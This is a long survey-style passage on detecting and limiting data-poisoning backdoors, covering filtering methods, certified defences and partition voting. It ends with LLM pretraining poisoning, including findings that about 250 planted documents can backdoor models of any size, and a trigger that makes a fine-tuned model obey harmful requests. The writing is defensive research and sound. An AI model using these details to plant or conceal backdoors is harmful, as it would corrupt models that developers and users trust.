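A trusted set can also expose backdoors if the defender uses it to interfere with training. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, point out that most earlier filters train a model in the usual way and rely on the poison standing out inside it. Their adaptive attacks had shown how an attacker can prevent this. But the attacker can't control what the defender does with the data afterwards, so the defender can train a model that fits poison and little else.

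They call their method confusion training. It works as follows:

1. Train a model on the suspect dataset in the usual way. If it contains a backdoor, the model learns it.
2. Take a batch of suspect examples with their given labels, and a batch of trusted examples with random wrong labels.
3. Train the model further on both batches, giving more weight to the trusted one:
$$\text{loss} = \frac{\ell_{\text{suspect}} + (\lambda - 1)\,\ell_{\text{trusted, wrong labels}}}{\lambda}, \qquad \lambda > 2.$$
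4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, drawing new wrong labels each time so that the model can't memorise them.
5. Discard the suspect examples with the highest losses, which should mostly be clean, and run further rounds on the rest. This raises the share of poison in the data used for training.
6. Flag every example in the original dataset whose given label matches the model's prediction.

Suppose some photographs in the dataset show dogs with yellow squares and are labelled "cat". The wrong labels on the trusted photographs repeatedly contradict what the model has learned about ears and whiskers, so it stops recognising ordinary cats. None of the trusted photographs has a yellow square, so nothing contradicts the rule that a square means "cat", and the model still labels the planted dogs "cat".

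The last step is the reverse of the cross-validation filters, which flag an example when the prediction and the label disagree. To avoid flagging clean examples, the method uses a test similar to SCAn's to find classes that appear to contain two groups, and examines only those classes. The trusted examples don't need labels, because the model from the first step can label them accurately enough.

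### How well confusion training works

Qi and colleagues used 2,000 trusted images by default, equal to 4% of CIFAR-10's training set. They tested 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on the GTSRB traffic-sign dataset. For every attack, the method removed on average at least 94% of the poisoned images and at most 3.5% of the clean ones. Each attack then succeeded less than 5% of the time on average.

The table compares it with SPECTRE on the three attacks designed to blend poison into the clean data. Each cell for a filter shows the share of poison removed, with the attack success rate after retraining in brackets. All figures are percentages.

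| Dataset and attack | Success, no filter | SPECTRE | Confusion training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, class-specific trigger | 99.6 | 100 (1.0) | 100 (1.2) |
| CIFAR-10, adaptive patches | 100 | 77.8 (1.1) | 96.0 (1.4) |
| CIFAR-10, adaptive overlaid picture | 84.8 | 90.2 (3.9) | 96.2 (2.2) |
| GTSRB, class-specific trigger | 99.8 | 0 (100) | 98.5 (1.9) |
| GTSRB, adaptive patches | 53.4 | 0 (52.8) | 94.2 (0.2) |
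| GTSRB, adaptive overlaid picture | 93.9 | 0 (93.4) | 98.3 (0.3) |

SPECTRE did much better against the adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 in these tests than in the earlier ones, where it removed almost none of the poison. The choice of network may explain the difference. Qi and colleagues found that poison from the overlaid-picture attack separated far more clearly in ResNet-18, which they used here, than in a much smaller network. On the traffic signs, SPECTRE failed against all three attacks even with the larger network.

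How well confusion training works also depends on the network. It worked consistently with ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 but often failed with VGG16 and DenseNet121, which Qi and colleagues say are harder to train.

With only 250 trusted images, the method still removed at least 84% of the poison on CIFAR-10, and no attack succeeded more than 5.2% of the time. But it discarded up to 21% of the clean images, because a small trusted set represents the clean data less well. The final models were still about 92% accurate. On ImageNet, which has 1.3 million training images, the method removed more than 99% of the poison from three simple attacks and only 0.1% of the clean images.

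Qi and colleagues also looked for attacks that might defeat the method. The method assumes that a model can still fit the poison after it has stopped recognising ordinary images. An all-to-all backdoor challenges this assumption because the attacker's label depends on what the picture shows. The method still removed 86.6% of that poison. It removed 83.6% of the poison for a backdoor triggered by rotating the image, which adds no visible pattern. Both attacks then succeeded less than 8% of the time. The researchers warn that stronger adaptive attacks may be possible and that the method has no mathematical guarantee.

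In a later comparison, *SAGE* reported worse results for confusion training against three clean-label backdoors that choose which images to poison by how much each one helps the attack. The backdoors still succeeded between 57% and 81% of the time.

### Verified examples of poison

The methods described so far use trusted examples only to represent good data. An expert who inspects a dataset carefully may also find some poisoned examples, and *SAGE* uses these along with the clean ones. Its standard test on CIFAR-10 used 22 verified images, of which 20 were clean (two from each of the ten classes) and two were poisoned.

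Twenty-two images are too few to train a useful classifier, so the method compares images by similarity instead. Its developers first trained a network on CIFAR-100, a separate collection of photographs, to give similar representations to images of the same class. This training doesn't use the suspect dataset, so poisoned examples in that dataset can't distort the representations.

Each unverified image $i$ then gets a score,

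$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is its similarity to verified image $j$, $g_j$ is 1 if that image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and $\tau$ controls how much the closest matches count. The filter removes images that score 0.5 or more.

Suppose $\tau$ is 10, and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned examples and 0.5 to all 20 clean ones. Its score is 0.85, so the filter removes it. If its similarity to the poisoned examples were 0.6, its score would be only 0.21. Because the clean examples outnumber the poisoned ones ten to one, an image must be noticeably closer to the poisoned examples to score high.

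The main tests used attacks meant to make the model misclassify one chosen image. The researchers planted 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 and tried three attacks, each at three strengths. On average, the filter found at least 480 of the 500 and removed between 769 and 995 images in total. It reduced the attacks' success rate from between 15% and 100% of trials to at most 5%.

The filter was less effective against four clean-label backdoors, whose success rates fell from about 90% to between 13% and 46%. FLARE reduced three of these rates to 10% or less, but the final models were only 46% to 55% accurate. With *SAGE*, accuracy stayed above 92%.

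When the researchers drew the clean examples at random instead of taking two from each class, the filter wrongly removed between 1,500 and 2,200 clean images, several times as many as with the balanced set. It also needed about five verified poisoned images instead of two to find a similar amount of poison.

The method assumes that the known poisoned images resemble the undiscovered ones. An attacker could make the poisoned images more varied, though this would probably weaken the attack. The developers have not tested this, or what happens if one of the 20 "clean" examples is poisoned.

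### When the trusted set contains poison

Many defences need far more than 22 verified examples. According to *SAGE*, some require 100 and others 1,000. By default, *De-Pois* requires verified examples equal to 20% of the training data, which is 10,000 images for CIFAR-10. As that share shrinks towards 0.5%, or 250 images, its accuracy and F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) fall from about 0.9 to 0.7.

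A larger trusted set is also more likely to contain a mistake. If a defender picks $m$ examples at random from a dataset with a poisoned share $\pi$, the chance that all are clean is about $(1-\pi)^m$. With 1% poison, that chance is 80% for 22 examples, 37% for 100 and less than 0.01% for 1,000.

*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested five defences with contaminated trusted sets and found that one poisoned image among 100 trusted ones can ruin a detector. *SAGE* cites this finding.

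| Defence | Poison in trusted set | Measure | Clean trusted set | Contaminated trusted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency-based detector | 1 of 100 | poison found | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD, which looks for backdoored models | 10 of 1,000 | detection score (guessing gives 50%) | 99.9% | 62.8% |
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 1,000 | attack success | 18.8% | 62.7% |
| I-BAU, which removes backdoors from models | 8 of 1,000 | attack success | 12.6% | 81.8% |
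| MW-Net, which reduces the effect of wrong labels | 20 of 100 | model accuracy | 91.2% | 81.8% |

The table doesn't support the claim in *SAGE* that all five defences collapse with less than 1% poison in the trusted set. Neural Cleanse had 3% poison in its trusted set, and MW-Net lost only about nine points of accuracy with 20% poison.

The frequency-based detector's result also seems to depend on the attack and the images chosen. In a later test with five attacks, Zeng and colleagues drew the detector's 100 trusted images at random from data with 5% poison. It found between 0.2% and 53% of the poison, compared with 89% to 100% when the trusted set was clean. These losses are still serious, but most are smaller than the drop to 3% caused by a single poisoned image.

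Checking the images by eye may not prevent this. Zeng and colleagues asked 48 professional annotators to look for poison in sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, of which 10% were poisoned. The annotators missed about 8% of the images with only a false label and 11% of those with both a false label and a trigger, but more than 86% of clean-label poison. They also wrongly flagged 9% of the clean images. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, so people might do better with larger ones.

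At these rates, it could be hard to find the two poisoned examples that *SAGE* needs. If 1% of a dataset were clean-label poison, annotators would have to look at about 1,400 images to catch two, and would wrongly flag about 130 clean ones. An expert would then have to examine every flagged image more closely.

### Sifting a clean subset

Zeng and colleagues propose extracting a trusted set from the poisoned data itself. This is easier than finding every poisoned example, because the defender needs only a small clean sample and can leave out any doubtful ones.

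Existing outlier tests were unsuitable for selecting clean images, even when the researchers kept only the images that looked least suspicious. One test ranked images by their distance from a reconstruction of a typical member of the class. Under a clean-label attack on the dog class, all 100 dog images that it ranked as most normal were poisoned.

Their own method, Meta-Sift, starts from the same observation as incompatibility clustering, that training on clean data does not help a model predict poison. It looks for a subset $B$ such that a model trained on $B$ does as badly as possible on everything else:

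$$\max_B \sum_{z \notin B} L(\theta_B, z), \qquad \theta_B = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{z \in B} L(\theta, z),$$

where $L$ is the loss. The subset must contain at least half of the data, with the same number of examples from each class. If clean examples are the majority and poison is what a clean model predicts worst, $B$ should be clean.

Trying every subset is impossible, so Meta-Sift gives each example a weight between 0 and 1. A small network learns to set the weights from the losses, lowering them for examples that a model trained on the rest of the data predicts badly. Several of these networks then assign weights to randomly cropped, rotated and blurred copies of each image. Meta-Sift averages these weights and keeps the images with the highest averages in each class.

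In tests on CIFAR-10 with 12 attacks, the 1,000 images the sifting method chose contained no poison in any run. The frequency-based detector found 88.5% of the poison from a simple patch attack when it used a sifted set, compared with 89.3% when it used a verified set. The sifted set can't be very large, though. On GTSRB, it stayed mostly clean up to about 2,000 images, or 5% of the dataset, against the hardest attack shown.

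Zeng and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the method and had the whole dataset. The attackers altered the poisoned images to give them low losses on a clean model or high weights from the sifting networks. Even so, all 1,000 images the method selected were clean. The researchers leave open whether a better attack could succeed, and the method probably would not work if most of a class were poisoned.

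A sifted set cannot fully replace verified examples, because it contains no information from outside the dataset. Sifting tends to keep images that are easy to predict from the rest of the data, so it would probably leave out both the poisoned photographs and the LaPerm cats. A defender who wanted to keep the LaPerms would still need someone to verify a few of them.

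## What can be guaranteed about a filtered dataset?

A defender might want a guarantee that the filter removed every bad example, or that any remaining ones can do only limited damage. No method is guaranteed to remove every backdoor example without assumptions about the data or the attack. Limits on the damage also depend on assumptions, but some limits hold even if the defender never learns which examples were bad.

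### Backdoors that nobody planted

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that, without assumptions about the data, a trigger is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature. For example, the hats that worked as a trigger in their experiment also appear in ordinary photographs.

A trigger can exist even in a dataset that nobody poisoned, such as ImageNet or CIFAR-10. Pasting a small tennis ball into a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier label the photograph "tennis ball", and adding antlers to an animal makes CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to label the image "deer".

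A detector that flags every example that teaches a model a trigger would have to flag the genuine deer with antlers in CIFAR-10, because they teach the model that antlers mean "deer". If its designers made an exception for antlers, an attacker could use antlers as the trigger, and the detector would let the attacker's examples through too.

Every detector must therefore assume something about poisoned examples, such as that they have distinct representations or that they don't help the model classify clean examples. The argument rules out a detector that works against all possible triggers, but a particular trigger, such as a coloured square in the corner, may still be easy to find.

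### Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is stronger than any other feature found in the same number of examples. As defined earlier, a feature's strength is the gain from one more training example.

Their reason is that a model trained without poison should hardly respond to the trigger, while a model trained on all the poison responds strongly, so the response must rise steeply at some amount of poison in between. They add that a natural feature stronger than the trigger would make a better trigger, so a defence would have no reason to prefer removing the attacker's. This second argument is less convincing for antlers, since deleting the examples of deer with antlers could make the model worse at recognising deer.

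The detection method has four steps:

1. Train many models, each on a random half of the dataset, and record every model's output on every example.
2. From these records, estimate a weight $w_{ij}$ for each pair of examples, which is the effect of including example $i$ in the training data on the output for example $j$.
3. Search for the group $G$ whose members help one another most, compared with how much the rest of the dataset helps them. With $n$ examples in all, the estimated strength of the feature they share is
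$$s(G) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{j \in G} \left[ \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{i \in G} w_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-|G|} \sum_{i \notin G} w_{ij} \right].$$
4. Remove the examples that turn up most often in high-scoring groups, and retrain.

Suppose that, in the set of 200 photographs, including one cat with a yellow square raises the output for the other seven by 0.30 on average, while including one of the remaining 192 photographs raises it by 0.01. The group of eight then has a strength of 0.29. For eight ordinary cats, the two averages might be 0.02 and 0.01, giving a strength of 0.01.

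Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the highest-scoring group is exactly the set of poisoned examples if the trigger is the strongest feature by a large enough margin, the estimated weights are accurate enough, and the number of poisoned examples is known. Even then, finding that group can take far too long, and commercial optimisation software needed several days for a simplified version of the problem. The researchers therefore used an approximate search, which the proof does not cover. It starts from a random group and swaps examples in and out while the score improves. They repeated it 1,000 times for each of several group sizes.

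### Results with 100,000 models per attack

The researchers tested eight backdoors on CIFAR-10, training 100,000 models for each. They usually removed the 10% of images with the highest scores. The table shows the retrained model's percentage accuracy on test images carrying the trigger for five of the eight attacks.

| Attack and share poisoned | No filter | Spectral signatures | Incompatibility clustering | Strongest feature |
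|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5% | 19.9 | 31.0 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| Wrong labels, 5% | 10.7 | 13.3 | 85.2 | 83.7 |
| Clean-label, distorted images, 5% | 41.9 | 85.6 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| Clean-label, trigger only, 5% | 71.7 | 82.7 | 82.3 | 84.0 |
| Clean-label, trigger only, 10% | 52.1 | 71.9 | 71.3 | 84.7 |

For all eight attacks, accuracy with the trigger was within one percentage point of accuracy without it, so the backdoors had practically stopped working. Filtering lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.6 to 3.3 points. When 1.5% of the images were poisoned, at least 85% of the removed images must have been clean.

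Incompatibility clustering did slightly better in six of the eight tests and needs far fewer models. The new method did better against the two attacks that added a trigger to correctly labelled images without distorting them. This kind of poison can violate the incompatibility assumption.

In one test with 5% poison, the strongest-feature assumption failed at first. Models trained on half the data had already seen so much poison that one more poisoned example made no difference, and the measured strength was close to zero. A score based on the true poisoned group separated poisoned from clean images only 61% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Training each model on 30% of the data instead raised this to 99%. The researchers could diagnose the problem because they knew which images were poisoned, but a defender would have to choose how much data to train each model on without that knowledge.

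### A ceiling on the damage

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) calculate how much harm an attacker could do with examples that pass the filter, instead of trying to find every poisoned example.

Suppose there are $n$ clean examples $D$, and the attacker adds $\varepsilon n$ poisoned ones. Let $F$ be the filter's acceptance region, and let $\hat\theta$ be the model that the defender ends up with. Write $\ell$ for the loss on one example and $L$ for the total loss on a dataset. For any other model $\theta$,

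$$\frac{1}{n} L(\hat\theta; D) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n} L(\theta; D) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y) \in F} \ell(\theta; x, y).$$

The inequality follows in three steps:

1. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned examples together, so the total for $\hat\theta$ can't be higher than the total for $\theta$.
2. For $\theta$, each poisoned example adds at most the loss of the worst example that the filter would accept.
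3. Losses are never negative, so the loss of $\hat\theta$ on the clean examples alone can't exceed its total.

Suppose some model has an average loss of 0.05 on the clean data, and a loss of at most 0.2 on any example that the filter would accept. If the attacker adds 30% poison, the defender's average loss on the clean data will be at most 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.11. If the filter accepted an example with a loss of 5, the bound from this model would be 1.55, which is useless because a linear classifier with all its weights at zero has a hinge loss of 1.

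To find the lowest upper bound on the loss, the algorithm alternates between choosing the worst example the filter would accept for the current model and adjusting the model to reduce the harm. The chosen examples form an attack. If training on them produces a loss close to the bound, the defender knows that the bound is not overly pessimistic.

The ceiling on test loss is approximate. Steinhardt and colleagues assume that a suitably constrained model has about the same loss on test data as on clean training data, and they ignore the effect of clean examples that the filter removes by mistake. Because the ceiling applies to the average loss, it offers little protection against a backdoor.

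### Filters fixed in advance and filters fitted to poisoned data

Steinhardt and colleagues combined two tests, one based on a point's distance to its class centre and the other on its distance along the line between the centres. They first assumed that the defender knew the true centres, so poison could not affect the filter. They then let the defender compute the centres from the poisoned data.

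MNIST-1-7 contains 13,007 handwritten 1s and 7s. Dogfish contains 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, each represented by 2,048 numbers from a neural network. IMDB has 25,000 film reviews with 89,527 distinct words. The table shows the error on test data under the strongest attacks the researchers found.

| Dataset | Centres | Poison added | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | true | 30% | at most 4% |
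| MNIST-1-7 | from poisoned data | 30% | about 37% |
| Dogfish | true | 30% | at most 4% |
| Dogfish | from poisoned data | 30% | 32 points higher than without poison |
| IMDB | true | 3% | 23%, up from 12% |

When the filter used the true centres, the ceiling on the average loss was below 0.1 for both image datasets, even with 30% poison. Every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so no attack that passed the filter could make the model misclassify more than 10% of the clean training images.

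When the defender computed the centres from poisoned data, the attacker could place a group of examples that shifted one centre and rotated the line between the two centres. The filter then accepted examples far outside the original region. Up to 5% poison still did little harm to the image datasets, and the worst loss on MNIST-1-7 was 0.13.

A fixed filter did not protect IMDB, where many words are irrelevant to whether a review is positive. Each irrelevant word gives the attacker another way to vary an example without moving the two classes further apart. The ceiling on the loss for IMDB was also well above the loss from the best attack found, so the true worst case is uncertain.

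### Searching for the best clean subset

A defender could instead try to choose the examples to discard and the model together. Ding, Yang and Huang studied this in *Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks* (2021) for support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest possible gap, or margin. If the attacker has added $z$ examples, the task is to discard $z$ examples so that the rest have the widest margin. Even with only 100 examples, there are about 17 trillion ways to discard 10 of them.

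Ding and colleagues prove that even a simpler version of the problem, in which the classifier only has to separate one set of points from the origin, is NP-complete. This means that no algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

The proof turns a standard logic puzzle into a dataset. For each true-or-false variable in the puzzle, the dataset contains two points on opposite sides of the origin. No straight boundary can separate both from the origin, so the defender must discard one, which amounts to choosing true or false. Each condition in the puzzle adds another point, which can stay outside a wide margin only if the choices satisfy that condition. Anyone who could always find the widest margin quickly could therefore solve the puzzle quickly.

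They also show that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best margin in time that grows only moderately with the dataset's size and the required precision. The construction requires more precision as the puzzle gets larger, so it doesn't rule out a fast way to get, say, 90% of the best margin. The result also concerns the hardest datasets, and ordinary ones may be easier. But even a perfect solution might keep some poison, because the subset with the widest margin isn't necessarily the clean one.

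### When DBSCAN finds all the poison

Ding and colleagues also analyse a filter based on DBSCAN, a clustering method that finds dense regions. A point is a core point if more than a chosen number of points lie within a distance $r$ of it. Core points within $r$ of one another join the same cluster, along with any other points within $r$ of them. The defender runs DBSCAN on each class and keeps only the largest cluster.

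In the earlier example, with five genuine cats near (4, 0) and four fakes at (−4, 3), all five distance and density scores ranked a genuine photograph as the most suspicious. With $r = 1.5$ and a minimum of more than three points, DBSCAN puts the cats in one cluster and the fakes in another. The defender keeps the larger cluster, which contains the cats. With six fakes, the same rule would keep the fakes and discard every genuine cat.

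Ding and colleagues prove that the largest cluster is exactly the clean data, with a fixed probability that depends on the sample size, if the data meet these conditions:

- The clean examples in each class are independent samples from one connected region with a smooth boundary.
- Every poisoned example lies more than some distance from that region, and $r$ is no larger than that distance.
- There are fewer poisoned examples than clean ones.
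- There are enough clean examples to fill the region without gaps.

The number needed depends on the data's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways the examples vary, however many features describe them. If the region is $\Delta$ across and has intrinsic dimension $\rho$, the required number grows at least as fast as $(\Delta/r)^{2\rho}$. For a region ten times as wide as $r$, this factor is 10,000 in two dimensions and 10 billion in five. Ding and colleagues say the requirement is probably too strict in practice, since a defence can work without removing every poisoned example.

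The other conditions can fail too. Clean-label poison may lie inside the clean region, and examples of a rare breed such as the LaPerm may form a separate cluster outside it, so the filter would delete them.

On a dataset of 8,124 mushrooms with 112 features, the DBSCAN filter had an F1 score between 0.72 and 0.87 against two attacks that added 4% to 10% poison. The other four filters never scored above 0.69. The defender adjusted $r$ until the filter discarded as many examples as had been poisoned. A real defender wouldn't know how many that was. Because the two numbers were equal, a score of 0.72 means that about 28% of the poison stayed in.

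### Limiting each example to one voting model

A defender can also leave all the poison in the data and restrict how much of the final model it can influence. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, do this in three steps:

1. Assign each training example to one of $k$ groups by a fixed rule that depends only on that example. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide the sum by $k$ and use the remainder as the group number.
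2. Train a separate model on each group.
3. To classify a new input, run all $k$ models on it and choose the class with the most votes.

Like the micro-models that cleaned network traffic, these models train on separate groups of examples and then vote, but their vote decides the final classification instead of what to delete. Adding or removing one training example changes only one group, so it can change at most one vote. This holds exactly only if training on the same group always produces the same model, so Levine and Feizi sort each group's examples and fix the random numbers used in training.

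If the winning class $c$ has $n_c$ votes, the result is certain to survive

$$\bar\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \ne c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

added or removed examples. The term $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ is 1 if class $c'$ would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 250 models classify a photograph, with 161 voting "cat", 60 voting "dog" and 29 voting for other classes. "Cat" leads "dog" by 101 votes, and each vote that switches from "cat" to "dog" reduces that lead by two. After 50 switches, "cat" still wins by 111 votes to 110, but a 51st could make "dog" win. The classification is therefore safe against any 50 added examples but only 25 altered ones, because altering an example counts as removing the old version and adding a new one.

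The defender doesn't need a clean copy of the data to use this result. If the votes come from a dataset with up to 50 additions, the same calculation shows that the clean dataset would also have given "cat". The poison therefore didn't change the answer, though "cat" may still be wrong.

The guarantee makes no assumption about what poison looks like, so the indistinguishability argument does not undermine it. Eight images of cats with yellow squares can change at most eight votes, whether an attacker or a shelter supplied them. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the method also protects against backdoors, provided that the trigger would not work without poisoned training data. A trigger that works without poisoning, such as a pasted-in tennis ball, could still fool all 250 models.

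### The price of the vote

Each model is trained on only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi measured the drawbacks on three datasets. In the table, the median guarantee is the largest number of added or removed examples for which at least half of the test images are still guaranteed to be classified correctly. The total time is for training all the models one after another on a single graphics processor.

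| Dataset | Models | Images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median guarantee | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none | 5.0 hours |
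| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 | 2.7 hours |

The method works well on handwritten digits, which a model can learn from very few examples. On CIFAR-10, the vote of 50 models was 70% accurate, while the ordinary models in earlier experiments were more than 90% accurate. The median guarantee covered only nine images. With 50 poisoned images, one of the attacks described earlier succeeded about 70% of the time against an ordinary model. Using 250 models lowered both the accuracy and the guarantee, so a lead like 161 to 60 would be unusual on CIFAR-10. Every prediction also requires running all the models.

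Khaddaj and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the importance of rare features. If only 20 training photographs show a LaPerm cat, at most 20 of the 250 models will be trained on one, and the rest can outvote them.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that better voting schemes can't greatly improve on partition voting. If the conjecture is right, partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the individual models learn from as few examples as possible. Larger gains would then have to come from models that need less data.

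The drawbacks are much smaller if the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn from all the images without their labels and use only its own group's labels for the final step. With 1,000 models, this version was 89.0% accurate on CIFAR-10, and its median guarantee covered 392 changed labels.

### Improvements in 2025 and 2026

The original guarantee assumes that one bad example is enough to change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many changed labels each model can withstand. For example, suppose ten models vote 8 to 2 and ties go to the current winner. The original method guarantees the result against three changed labels, because a fourth might reverse it. If changing any model's vote takes at least 60 labels, changing four votes takes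 at least 240, so the result is safe against 239.

On CIFAR-10, ten models analysed in this way had a median guarantee of 219 changed labels, compared with 173 for 1,000 models of the same type. Levine and Feizi's figure of 392 is higher but came from different models, so the main gain is needing far fewer models. In several tests, a single model trained on all the data had stronger guarantees than a group of voting models, so Mohgaonkar and colleagues question whether splitting the data helps. Their most precise calculations cover only changed labels and are exact only for infinitely wide neural networks.

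*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) instead certifies the training process itself. Defenders might combine this approach with voting. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that the bounds one existing method of this kind places on a model's parameters can become too loose to be useful after a few training steps.

In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) train models on random samples of the data and add random noise to the features, the labels and the input to be classified. Their guarantee depends on how many examples the attacker alters, how much each one changes and how large the trigger is. It can therefore cover a trigger that works without poisoned training data, if the trigger changes the input little enough. It does not cover attackers who add or delete examples.

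*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends partition voting to data whose examples are connected, such as the members of a social network. It assigns each connection to a group according to the features of the two examples it joins, so changing one connection can't move any of the others to a different group.

Voting may also work better against real attacks than the guarantees suggest. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) had 20 language models vote on each successive piece of text. The attacker manipulated 10% of the data recording which answers people preferred, to promote a chosen subject such as Starbucks. The attack succeeded 9% to 47% of the time against a single model, but at most 3% of the time against the vote.

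## Do these methods work on training data for language models?

Most of the experiments so far used photographs with one label each. A language model learns from unlabelled text by predicting each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. In the first stage, pretraining, the text comes mostly from the web. In a later stage, fine-tuning, developers train the model on a much smaller dataset, often of instructions paired with responses.

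Some of the earlier methods need labels or classes, which web pages don't have. A voting filter compares a predicted label with a recorded one, and activation clustering checks for two groups within one class. Methods that train repeatedly also need much more compute. Five-fold cross-validation trains five models, each on 80% of the data, which takes about four times as much compute as training one model on all of it.

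A third difficulty is that a large text corpus contains many small but legitimate groups, whereas a class of cat photographs can reasonably be expected to form roughly one group. Suppose 250 web pages are about LaPerm cats and the same few breeders wrote most of them. The pages would share unusual words and lie close together, just as planted documents might.

Two steps survive. Clustering doesn't need labels, only representations, and an existing text encoder can supply these, usually called embeddings, without training on the suspect data. Held-out testing doesn't need labels either, because the text supplies the right answers. A model trained on other documents predicts each token of document $x$, and its average loss over the $L$ tokens is

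$$\ell(x) = -\frac{1}{L} \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

A high loss means that the document is unlike what the model has learned to expect.

Developers already cluster embeddings of web data, but they do it to choose varied training data rather than to catch attackers. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes this process for the image model DINOv2. Its developers computed embeddings for some trusted collections and for 1.2 billion web images, removed near-duplicates, and then used clustering and nearest-neighbour searches to select 142 million images. The same steps could be applied to text. However, Gupta and Passerone list activation clustering as a defence that is untested on very large unlabelled datasets.

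How well clustering isolates planted documents depends heavily on the number of clusters. If k-means divides 100 million documents into 10,000 clusters, each holds 10,000 documents on average, so 250 planted ones would make up only 2.5% of a cluster even if they all landed in the same one. With a million clusters of about 100 documents each, the planted ones could fill two or three clusters by themselves. But the defender would have a million clusters to judge, and nearly all the odd ones would be genuine, like the LaPerm pages.

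### Does a larger model take more poison?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attackers need to control more pretraining data as models get larger. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model.

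The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They usually used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. With three runs of each combination, they trained 72 models in all.

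The backdoor was narrow. It was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is $e^{\ell}$ and rises as text becomes harder to predict. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, but failed at every size with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

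Three document counts are too few to show whether the requirement is exactly constant. It could have grown with model size from just over 100 documents to 250 without changing any of these outcomes. If anything, the training curves that Anthropic published suggest that it fell as models got larger. The smallest model began to produce gibberish after seeing roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, and the two largest after about 100 to 125.

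Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two other settings. In one, they varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5% for a backdoor that made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

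Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complicated behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The researchers also didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic safety training. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

### What a fixed number means for a filter

If the number of poisoned documents stays at 250 while the corpus grows, a filter's precision falls. In a corpus of 100 million documents, a filter with a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 100,000 clean ones, so its precision could not exceed 0.25% even if it found all 250 poisoned ones.

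| Documents in corpus | False positive rate | Clean documents flagged | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1% | 1,000 | 20% |
| 100 million | 0.1% | 100,000 | 0.25% |
| 100 million | 0.001% | 1,000 | 20% |
| 10 billion | 0.1% | 10 million | 0.0025% |

A reviewer who spent one minute on each document would need about 1,700 hours to read 100,000 documents. Deleting them all unread would be much faster and would remove only 0.1% of the corpus, so low precision matters less here than it did for small image datasets. However, the deletions would be spread unevenly across topics. If the filter tends to flag small groups of similar pages, it could delete everything the corpus contains about a narrow topic, such as LaPerm cats.

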